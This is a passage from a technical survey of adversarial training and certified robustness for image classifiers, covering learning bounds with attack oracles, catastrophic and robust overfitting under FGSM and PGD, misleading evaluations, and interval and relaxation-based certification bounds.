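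With 1,000 examples and $L=10$, the robust error is at most 3.4% with 95% probability. In general, the algorithm needs on the order of $(L+\log(1/\delta))/\tau$ examples. When $L$ is much larger than $V$, a trainer who knows $U$ would need far fewer.

### Fewer examples, more attacks

Montasser and colleagues give a second algorithm whose sample size, about $V(V^*)^2/\tau$ ignoring logarithms, does not depend on $L$. It runs CycleRobust on every small subset of the training data, then looks for a majority vote of the resulting classifiers that is correct on every permitted perturbation.

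The algorithm needs a finite list of perturbations to check. Two perturbations of the same example are equivalent if exactly the same classifiers are wrong on them, so the list needs only one of each kind. The algorithm finds new kinds by sending the oracle an artificial classifier that is right only on perturbations equivalent to those already listed. Any new kind of perturbation is an error for this classifier, so the oracle must return one if it exists. If the oracle finds no error, the list is complete for that example. Boosting then produces a vote that is right on the whole list.

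This requires about $2^{V^2(V^*)^2}L$ oracle calls, with constants and logarithms left out of the exponent. An open question posed in 2021 was whether the dependence on $V$ and $V^*$ could be polynomial. Montasser's bagging result shows that it can, because CycleRobust can carry out the training runs that bagging needs. The number of oracle calls then falls to $L$ times a polynomial in $V$ and $V^*$.

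The factor $L$ is unavoidable for some classes. In one example, the data consist of point 1, labelled positive, and point 1,024, labelled negative, with equal probability. A secret threshold divides the line, and the adversary can move each example to any point on its own side of the threshold. The learner knows everything except the threshold, which it must find exactly to reach a robust error of zero. The oracle returns the misclassified point nearest to the original example, which reveals only whether the guess was too low or too high. By the theorem, some threshold requires at least $\tfrac12\log_2 1023$ queries, just under five. If the learner knew $U$, it would need no queries.

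As thresholds are added, the number of queries grows in proportion to $L$ while $V$ stays at 1. For real-valued thresholds, no fixed number of queries is enough. For an arbitrary class, Montasser and colleagues proved only that the number must grow at least like $\log\log L$, but this still shows that no class with infinite $L$ is learnable in this model. This rules out linear classifiers with real weights, although another method can learn them from attack queries if the numbers also have limited precision and an efficient description of $U$ is available.

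When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the simplest guarantee is much weaker, because a weighted vote of online learners is only guaranteed a robust error of at most twice the lowest in the class, plus $\tau$. The algorithm in the 2021 paper removes the factor of two, but it makes up to about $2^nL$ oracle calls because it tries every subset of the data to find the largest one that some classifier fits robustly.

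### Limits on the number of successful attacks

The online learner also gives a guarantee against an actual attacker, who need not be exact and may change methods over time. Suppose the learner deploys a classifier, an attacker perturbs a stream of new examples, and the learner sees the perturbed input and its true label after each successful attack. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, each successful attack is a mistake in the online game, so at most $L$ attacks can succeed. With the 1,024 thresholds, at most ten can succeed, however long the stream.

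The secret-threshold example gives a lower bound here too. Some attacker can succeed about five times even if the learner knows the distribution of unperturbed inputs perfectly.

This guarantee limits the total number of successful attacks but not their timing. An attacker can wait for a million inputs before using an attack the learner has never seen. The learner must also be able to detect successful attacks and update the deployed classifier.

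### What an imperfect attack can guarantee

Most trainers have to finish training before deployment, with an attack such as PGD that can miss errors. For an attack $A$, let $\mathrm{err}_A(h)$ be the probability that $A$, applied to the classifier $h$ and a random example, returns a point that $h$ misclassifies. Montasser and colleagues prove that, in the realisable case, a learner can bring $\mathrm{err}_A(h)$ below $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of examples and a number of attacks that are both of order

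$$\frac{L\,\log(L/\delta)}{\tau}.$$

The learner tests its current classifier on fresh examples, updates it after every successful attack, and returns the first classifier that withstands a set number of attacks in a row. With $L=10$, the learner produces at most 11 classifiers. If the required number is 537, the chance of returning a classifier with $\mathrm{err}_A$ above 1% is at most 5%, and the whole process uses fewer than 6,000 examples.

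The theorem calls a case realisable if some classifier $h^*$ in the class has $\mathrm{err}_A(h^*)$ equal to 0 or arbitrarily close to it. This condition is too weak for the bound of $L$ mistakes, which also requires $h^*$ to be right at the points that $A$ returns when it attacks other classifiers. Suppose an attack never fools one unknown classifier out of a million, but fools every other classifier on at least half of the examples, using points that give no information about which classifier is the exception. The class can have a Littlestone dimension of 1, but the learner can only find the exception by trial and error. The stronger condition holds if $A$ always returns points in $U(x)$ and $h^*$ has zero robust error.

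Even with this correction, the guarantee covers only future attacks by $A$. A one-dimensional example shows how little that can mean. Let every example be positive and sit at $x=0$, let the adversary move it by at most 1, and consider a network with a single ReLU,

$$s(x)=1-0.5\,x-4.5\max(0,\,-0.5-x),$$

which predicts "positive" when $s(x)>0$. At $x=0$ the score falls to the right, so FGSM and PGD started from the original input both move right. They end at $x=1$, where the score is 0.5 and the prediction is correct. These attacks therefore fail on every example, and $\mathrm{err}_A=0$. An attack that moves left reaches $x=-1$, where the score is $-0.75$. The network's robust error is 1.

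Extra PGD steps would not find the error, but repeated random starts probably would. A random start falls between $-1$ and $-0.5$ a quarter of the time, and PGD then reaches the error, so 20 random starts all miss it with probability 0.3%. A trainer who uses PGD without random starts would see no successful attack and keep this network, even if the model class also contained the constant classifier "positive", which is fully robust.

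The algorithm whose sample size does not depend on $L$ no longer works with an imperfect attack. Montasser and colleagues say this without giving details, but two steps clearly depend on an exact oracle. The list of perturbations is complete only if a failed attack proves there is nothing left to find. The final vote also relies on $U(x)$ being the same for every classifier. If most voters are right at every point of $U(x)$, then so is the vote. An imperfect attack may test different points for different classifiers. It can fail against each of three classifiers and still defeat their vote by finding a point it had not tried before, where two of them are wrong.

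### The same split for wide networks

An imperfect attack leads to the same kind of guarantee when one analyses gradient descent on a network. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* considers ReLU networks of width $w$ with $H$ trained layers, and an arbitrary attack $A$. Let $F_A(\theta)$ be the average training loss at the points that the attack returns, and $F_*(\theta)$ the average worst-case loss. The parameters must stay in a small region $B$ around their random starting values, where each layer's weights may move by at most $\rho/\sqrt w$. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability some step $t$ among the first $T$ has

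$$F_A(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\in B}F_*(\theta)+\tau.$$

The left-hand side is the loss under the training attack, but the right-hand side contains the true worst-case loss of the best network in the region. Neither side includes the trained network's own worst-case loss, $F_*(\theta_t)$, which is never below $F_A(\theta_t)$ and can be much higher. The theorem also covers an "attack" that returns $x$ unchanged, but then it guarantees only a low ordinary training loss. With an exact adversary, $F_A$ equals $F_*$, so the theorem bounds the worst-case training loss.

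The two sides differ because of how the proof compares networks. Near its starting point, a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters, so the loss at any fixed perturbed input is almost convex in $\theta$. At each step, the proof compares the current network, $\theta_t$, with the best one, $\theta_*$, at the same perturbed inputs. The attack is run against $\theta_t$ to produce those inputs, and the loss of $\theta_*$ on them can't exceed the worst-case loss of $\theta_*$. The comparison doesn't require the attack to be good, or even to vary continuously with $\theta$.

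The required width grows like $\rho^9H^{16}/\tau^7$, so halving $\tau$ multiplies this bound by 128. The width must also be at least of order $d^2$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The number of steps grows only like $\rho^2H^2/\tau^2$. The paper also proves that if training examples have compatible labels wherever their perturbation sets meet, a network with a small worst-case training loss exists near the starting point, although the width needed for this can be exponential in $d$.

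The same paper shows that robust fitting requires a larger class than ordinary fitting. Any class that can robustly fit every set of $n$ examples with compatible labels must have a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, while a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough for ordinary fitting. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, $nd$ is about 150 million. Under the 2026 sample bounds, robustness adds at most a constant factor to the worst-case number of examples for a fixed class. But a robust classifier may require a class with a much larger VC dimension, and the bound grows in proportion to that dimension.

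### Attackers with limited computing power

In the examples so far, errors that an attack misses are dangerous because a better attack may find them. Cryptography suggests a case where errors exist but no attacker can find them in a feasible amount of time.

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. In this example, every message has exactly one valid signature, and each input consists of a long random serial number and two slots. Each slot contains the true label, which is positive or negative with equal probability, and a signature of the serial number together with that label. The adversary may rewrite one slot completely but cannot change the serial number. If each slot counts as one coordinate, this is otherwise an $\ell_0$ adversary with $k=1$.

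A classifier can look for a slot with a valid signature and return its label. The attacker always leaves at least one slot untouched, so erasing the other does not help. To cause an error, the attacker must produce a valid signature for the wrong label. Copying one from another input fails because the serial numbers differ. An attacker with limited computing power therefore succeeds only with negligible probability.

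An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one is valid. It can then turn a positive example and the negative example with the same serial number into the same input, with a correctly signed "positive" in the left slot and a correctly signed "negative" in the right one. Every classifier is wrong about one of the two examples, so none can do better than a constant classifier, whose robust error is one half.

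The signature-checking classifier does even worse against an unlimited attacker. If it always reads the same slot first, its robust error is 1, because the attacker can put a correctly signed wrong label in that slot. Under every efficient attack, however, its error rate is almost zero. If real attackers face the same limits on computing power, the near-zero rate is the relevant one. A perfect attack oracle would then be misleading, because it would return forged signatures that those attackers could not produce.

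This security depends on the unproved assumption that forging signatures is hard for randomly chosen keys, which would be false if P = NP. The NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks doesn't provide the same protection, because it is a worst-case result, and errors in a typical trained network may still be easy to find.

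## How does a weak inner attack change the trained network?

A network can withstand the attack it was trained against and still fail against another. To measure this, researchers train similar networks against attacks of different strengths, then test them all with a strong attack.

### Steps and restarts

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find much higher losses. In training, they ran PGD from only one random starting point per image in each epoch (one pass through the training data), since the image gets a new start in the next epoch anyway.

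When they tested the finished MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.3$, extra steps and starts did make a difference.

| PGD steps | Random starts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3 |

The weakest of these tests, a single 40-step run, found errors on 6.8% of the images, about a third fewer than the strongest, which found errors on 10.7%. Tests that reach similar losses can differ this much because a small rise in the loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image close to the decision boundary. Restarts don't always matter, though. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) tested an ImageNet network at $\epsilon=2/255$, and using ten starts instead of one lowered its accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43%.

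Replacing PGD with FGSM in training had a far larger effect. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large $\epsilon$, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD attacks, because they fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. For smaller $\epsilon$, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same points as PGD. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, Wong and colleagues trained a network with FGSM that classified 85.2% of the original images correctly, but 0.0% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. A network trained on seven-step PGD classified 50.7% correctly under the same attack.

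### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with FGSM loses its robustness suddenly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed an 18-layer network through training on CIFAR-10. At first FGSM solved the inner problem well, and PGD never found an average loss more than 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. It affects both training and test images.

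The collapse came after 19 epochs in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) and around epoch 13 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). The second paper also produced the collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, a different attack, and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack.

A small example shows how training can defeat FGSM without removing any errors. Suppose there are two classes, and the loss along the direction that FGSM chooses is

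$$0.1+6t(1-t),$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the original image to 1 at the corner of the box. The slope at $t=0$ is 6, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of 6.1 at the corner. The true loss there is only 0.1, and training on that point barely changes the network. Halfway along, the loss is 1.6, well above $\log 2$, so the network misclassifies that point. PGD with steps a quarter as long stops there and finds the error. Bending the loss in this way lowers the training loss just as well as making the whole box safe.

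Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at $x$ and the input gradient at a random point of the box. It equals 1 when the loss is linear on the box, and FGSM is then exact. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the gradient at the original image carried almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the box.

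They also produced the collapse at $\epsilon=10/255$ in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. Its ReLUs were mostly off on the original image, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on and so changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

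FGSM training works at first because randomly initialised networks are nearly linear on the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 at initialisation for a one-layer network with very many filters and image patches, and they measured 0.85 in the 18-layer network.

Robey and colleagues trained a network with FGSM. Its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 42.6% at the best checkpoint and 1.5% at the last. Its accuracy under FGSM was 94% at both checkpoints, higher than on the original images (82.0% and 75.4%). An exact adversary could never do worse than leaving the image unchanged, so FGSM must have been making the correct class easier to recognise. Mądry and colleagues call this effect label leaking.

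Whether the network collapses also depends on the training data. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered the collapse by adding features to the images that help classify them but are not enough for robust classification. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the training images by the length of their input gradients. With large attack steps at $\epsilon=12/255$, networks trained on the long-gradient images collapsed, while those trained on the short-gradient images did not.

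### Why random starts help, and when they fail

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training can succeed if each attack starts from a random point in the box. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\epsilon=8/255$, all with the same accelerated training techniques. The PGD attack in the third column again uses 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Original images (%) | PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
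|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1 | 38.9 | 8 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

They also checked two small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which rules out that PGD had missed errors. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the exact robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training with random starts and 96.7% after PGD training. Both networks were trained at $\epsilon=0.3$, but the solver's optimisation problems were too large to solve at that radius. Training with a one-step attack can therefore produce real robustness, at least in a small network at a small radius.

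Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by adding variety, since plain FGSM produces only perturbations at the corners of the allowed box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every perturbation found by ten-step PGD to a corner before training on it. The resulting network's robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't necessary.

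Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. The attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ from a uniformly random point and clips the result to the box. For $\alpha\le2\epsilon$, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation, as a fraction of FGSM's, is

$$\sqrt{\frac13+\frac12\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\Big)^2-\frac16\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\Big)^3}.$$

For $\alpha=1.25\epsilon$, the step of 10/255 in the table, the fraction is 0.89, equivalent to changing every coordinate by about 7/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. For $\alpha=2\epsilon$, the step of 16/255 with which training collapsed, the fraction is 1, because every coordinate ends at the edge of its range wherever it started.

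If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work equally well. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, compared with 45.6% for random starts and 36.4% for the full step. (For $\ell_0$ sets, by contrast, shortening the perturbation did not help, because the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels.)

A shorter perturbation only moves the collapse to a larger radius. Random starts raised the largest radius at which FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 from $\epsilon=6/255$ to $9/255$, but at $10/255$ robust accuracy was again zero. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger radii. At $16/255$, random-start FGSM reached 22.2% robust accuracy when training was stopped before the collapse, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. The pattern did not hold on ImageNet, where random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs at $6/255$ and plain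 FGSM did not, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

They prevent the collapse directly with GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x),y),\,\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x'$ is the FGSM point and $\eta$ is a random perturbation. *SORA* (2026) sets $\lambda=0.2$ when it uses GradAlign as a baseline for a newer fast method. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse even at $\epsilon=32/255$. However, the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* instead adapts the step size to each image, which allowed larger steps without a collapse.

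### Adapting the number of steps

Another approach is to use several attack steps only when the loss is too curved for a single step. The schedule based on the first-order stationary condition decides this separately for each image. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, decide it once per epoch, using an attack whose perturbation length indicates the curvature.

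The Frank-Wolfe attack repeatedly moves the perturbation $\delta$ part of the way towards the corner that FGSM would choose at the current point:

$$\delta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big).$$

The first step has $\gamma=1$ and lands on FGSM's corner. If the gradient keeps its signs there, the second step changes nothing, and more steps would be wasted. Where a sign flips, the two steps partly cancel. If a share $\rho$ of the coordinates flip, the perturbation after two steps has

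$$\sqrt{1-4\rho\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

of the greatest possible length. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, this is 0.95 if 10% of the signs flip and 0.84 if 30% do. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts saw as few as 10% flip in robust networks and always more than 30% in collapsed ones. The two-step attack succeeded only 16% of the time on a collapsed network, but its short perturbations still gave the collapse away.

At the start of each epoch, their algorithm runs this two-step attack on a few batches. If the average length is above a threshold, it halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch; otherwise it adds two, up to a maximum. The table compares this algorithm with other methods on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$. All the methods fine-tuned a network that had already had ordinary training. "Free" training uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the parameters, and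 repeats each batch several times.

| Training | Original images (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 78.4 | 36.0 | 11 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 78.0 | 36.4 | 32 |
| FGSM with adapted step size | 84.0 | 39.7 | 14 |
| "Free", 12 repeats | 76.5 | 41.0 | 27 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.4 | 44.1 | 15 |
| Frank-Wolfe, adaptive | 82.3 | 45.1 | 17 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 82.5 | 45.5 | 28 |
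| PGD, 10 steps | 82.3 | 45.4 | 50 |

The adaptive method comes within 0.3 points of ten-step PGD in a third of the time, but plain two-step PGD is only one point behind the adaptive method and slightly faster. Adaptation matters more at $\epsilon=16/255$, where accuracy under 50-step PGD was 24.8% with two-step training, 29.6% with the adaptive method and 31.3% with ten-step training. The adaptive method took less than half as long as ten-step training. The comparison may be unfair to GradAlign, which trained at a tenth of the shared initial learning rate because it could not reach high accuracy at the full rate.

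### Robust overfitting

A stronger inner attack prevents catastrophic overfitting, but networks trained on multi-step attacks can still lose robustness late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point the robust loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images. Stopping training earlier reduced the robust test error of a CIFAR-10 network from 31.1% to 28.4% for an $\ell_2$ adversary with radius 128/255.

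This robust overfitting is slower than a catastrophic collapse, and it leaves the network robust on its training images. Robey and colleagues' network trained on ten-step PGD had 46.7% accuracy under that attack at its best checkpoint and 39.9% at the last, whereas their FGSM-trained network lost almost all its accuracy under attack. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM training with GradAlign ran for 200 epochs without a collapse, but training for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images.

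Researchers disagree about why robustness declines on test images. Robey and colleagues blame the attacker's surrogate loss, because networks trained with BETA, their margin-based attack, showed almost no decline. But PGD maximises the same surrogate on training and test images, so a poor surrogate does not by itself explain why robustness improves on the training images while declining on the test images. BETA's longer search may also have made the training images harder to fit.

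A simpler explanation is that the network memorises how to resist attacks on particular training images. This explains the gap in robustness between training and test images, and it fits the theoretical examples in which robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. It does not explain why overfitting harms adversarial training so much more than ordinary deep learning. Rice and colleagues point out that in ordinary deep learning, networks that fit their training data perfectly often still do well on test data.

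Rice and colleagues also tie robust overfitting to the learning-rate schedule. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. Robust test accuracy jumped at that point and then declined. A lower learning rate lets the network fit individual images more closely, so this pattern is compatible with memorisation. A two-class task could help decide between the explanations, because the cross-entropy and margin objectives have the same exact maximisers there. If robust overfitting still occurred, the mismatch between the objectives could not be its only cause.

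Overfitting distorts comparisons between methods, whatever its cause. Rice and colleagues found that the original PGD training, when stopped early, matched the robustness of the best methods of the time. Some of the apparent progress of those methods may therefore have come from comparing them with overfitted networks.

### When a weak attack misleads the evaluation

During a catastrophic collapse, accuracy under FGSM doubles at the moment the network loses all its robustness. Wong and colleagues therefore monitor accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stop training when it drops suddenly.

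PGD can be misleading too. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. Half the time the procedure picks a class at random, and otherwise it draws one from the network's probabilities. A correct class earns a reward of 1, and training makes rewarded choices more likely. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way and one trained on cross-entropy. Neither was trained on adversarial examples.

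| Attack | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| $\ell_2$ PGD, radius 7 | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| $\ell_2$ examples made on the cross-entropy network, radius 7 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD, $\epsilon=8/255$ | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 |

An advantage of 51 points under $\ell_2$ PGD shrinks to less than three points under every other attack. The transferred examples in the third row lie in the same ball of radius 7 that PGD searched, so the network's robust accuracy at that radius is at most 8.3%, and PGD's estimate of 55.8% was at least 47 points too high. The Auto-PGD figures are weaker evidence of this error because Auto-PGD probably searched a smaller set than PGD, given that the cross-entropy network did better under Auto-PGD.

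PGD failed because the gradient kept changing direction. In the attack on the cross-entropy network, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8. On the other network it was about $-0.2$, so successive steps partly cancelled. Accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 55.8% as the radius of the ball grew from 0.5 to 7, which was also a sign that the attack was failing. A radius of 7 is about four times the length of the longest perturbation in the usual $\ell_\infty$ box of 8/255, and an undefended network should lose much more accuracy at that radius.

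Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more credible gain. The resulting network had 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training on cross-entropy. But its 48.6% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD still overstated its robustness, since its accuracy was only 22.6% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network.

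Transferred examples can also be a weak test of an adversarially trained network if they come from a network with ordinary training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, attacked adversarially trained ImageNet networks with examples made on other networks at $\epsilon=16/255$. The targets kept an average accuracy of 48.1% when the source networks had ordinary training, and 13.2% when the sources were adversarially trained too. Likewise, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy against examples from a copy trained only on original images, and 64.2% against examples from an adversarially trained copy.

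### How much do extra steps add?

Robey and colleagues tested leading networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.7%, for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$. That network dates from 2023, so the current record is at least that high.

Beyond a certain point, extra attack steps during training add little to accuracy under attack. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts' experiments at $\epsilon=8/255$, going from two steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 points, and five steps were enough for the full gain. At $16/255$, the same change raised accuracy from 16.5% to 22.6%, so a stronger attack helps more when larger perturbations are allowed.

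Model size and training data seem to matter more at the usual radius. The group that trained the 70.7% network also trained a smaller one, with 28 narrower layers instead of 70, which reached 67.3%. Five of the networks that Robey and colleagues list share the larger architecture, with accuracies from 63.4% to 70.7%. The difference must come from the data and the training method, though the list doesn't separate the two. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a 2020 evaluation in which only semi-supervised methods, which add unlabelled images to the training set, improved on standard PGD training. None of these comparisons varies steps, data and size in a single experiment, so they give only a rough ranking.

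Training against a strong attack can make a network worse if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training had made them accurate. The loss under PGD fell with larger networks.

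## What happens when the inner maximum is overestimated?

Certified training overestimates the inner maximum by replacing it with a computable upper bound, so a small enough training loss proves that the network is robust on the training examples. By contrast, an attack that misses the worst perturbation makes the training loss too low.

The bound starts from the leads $M_j(x')$ of the wrong classes over the true one. For each wrong class $j$, the trainer computes a number $\overline M_j$ that $M_j$ cannot exceed anywhere in $U(x)$. Cross-entropy increases with every lead, so

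$$\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\;\le\;\overline\ell_\theta(x,y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\overline M_j}\Big).$$

As with the exact maximum, a bound below $\log 2$ proves that the network classifies all of $U(x)$ correctly. The bound can exceed the true maximum even when every $\overline M_j$ is exact, because different perturbations may maximise different leads.

### What remains to be proved on new inputs

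The proof covers only the training examples. For a test image, a verifier has to bound the leads again with the finished network, and it can use a tighter and slower bound than the one used in training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. Once the network is in use and the true labels are unknown, the verifier can prove that a prediction is stable, but not that it is right.

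Yin and colleagues point out that analyses of certified training usually concern the training error and give no guarantee for new inputs. As an example of how large the gap can be, they cite a CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD, that had 96% accuracy under attack on the training images and 47% on the test images. A test set of 10,000 images gives an estimate of certified accuracy on new inputs with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, provided that nobody has used those images to choose the network.

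### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose that input $j$ of a linear layer lies within $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$. Moving this input by up to $r_j$ changes output $i$ by up to $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$, and in the worst case all these changes have the same sign. The output therefore lies in an interval with

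$$\text{centre}\;\sum_j W_{ij}c_j+b_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{radius}\;\sum_j|W_{ij}|\,r_j.$$

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns an interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\,\max(0,u)]$. The next linear layer starts from the centre and radius of this new interval. The whole computation takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes through the network.

For a two-class linear classifier, the interval bound equals the exact worst-case margin, $m-\epsilon\|w\|_1$. In a deeper network it loses accuracy, because each layer treats its inputs as if they could vary independently. A very small network shows the effect:

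$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.5,\qquad 0\le x\le1.$$

The two ReLUs always cancel, so the output is always 0.5. IBP gives each ReLU the interval $[0,1]$. The output layer has weights $1$ and $-1$, so its centre is $0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$ and its radius is $0.5+0.5=1$. The output interval is therefore $[-0.5, 1.5]$, so IBP cannot certify that the output is positive. Splitting the input range into three equal pieces would be enough here, since IBP would then bound the output between 0.17 and 0.83 on each piece. Splitting all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image the same way would produce $3^{3072}$ pieces.

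Training on the bound can also shrink the weights until the proof succeeds. If the output weights are $v$ and $-v$, the function is the same for every $v$, but the interval is $0.5\pm v$, so any $v$ below 0.5 allows a proof. In a real network, smaller weights usually change the function too. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) attribute the low accuracy of IBP-trained networks on original images to this excessive regularisation in *Certified Training*. They found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Seven layers that each widen an interval by a factor of 10, with ReLUs between them that each halve it, would widen it more than 150,000 times overall. Trainers therefore start with $\epsilon=0$ and increase it gradually.

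### Linear and semidefinite relaxations

Linear relaxations keep track of how units depend on one another. If the input $\hat z$ of a ReLU can lie anywhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $z$ satisfies

$$\lambda\hat z\;\le\;z\;\le\;\lambda(\hat z-l),\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l}.$$

The DeepZ relaxation uses these two lines. CROWN uses the same upper line, but its lower line is $z\ge0$ if $-l\ge u$ and $z\ge\hat z$ otherwise. Both substitute the lines backwards through the network to bound the output by linear functions of the input, which are easy to optimise over a box. In the small network above, both ReLUs are always on and equal $x$, so they cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5. If $x$ can range from $-1$ to 1, DeepZ bounds the output between 0 and 1, while IBP still gives $-0.5$ to $1.5$.

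Each ReLU's lines depend on its own $l$ and $u$, so CROWN has to repeat the backward substitution for the units of every layer. In the experiments in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), it ran out of memory on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. A hybrid, CROWN-IBP, needs less computation because it computes intervals for the hidden layers and substitutes backwards only from the output.

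Semidefinite relaxations also track products of pairs of units. This gives a tighter bound for the earlier network that counts the edges between two groups of nodes. For a triangle, the network's true maximum is 2. IBP allows each of the six ReLUs to reach 1, which gives a bound of 6. The upper lines of the linear relaxation add up to 1 for each edge, which gives a bound of 3. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each node's group, $+1$ or $-1$, with a vector $v_i$ of length 1 and counts $(1-v_i\cdot v_j)/2$ for each edge. The best choice is three vectors 120 degrees apart, which gives 0.75 per edge and a bound of 2.25.

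The name refers to the matrix of all the products $v_i\cdot v_j$, which is positive semidefinite. Such matrices form a convex set, so the optimisation is tractable, but for a general network the matrix needs a row and a column for every unit, which means 100 million entries for 10,000 units. Yin and colleagues analyse a bound of this kind for networks with one hidden layer, and Jovanović and colleagues describe the approach as limited to smaller networks.

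### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Experiments often show that tighter bounds are worse for training. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks on five different bounds and certified each network with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness separately, by how many images it could certify on one normally trained MNIST network across a range of $\epsilon$. The bound hBox uses intervals only for ReLUs that can switch. The last two columns give certified accuracy in percent.

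| Bound | Tightness score | Continuous? | Sensitivity | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2 | out of memory |

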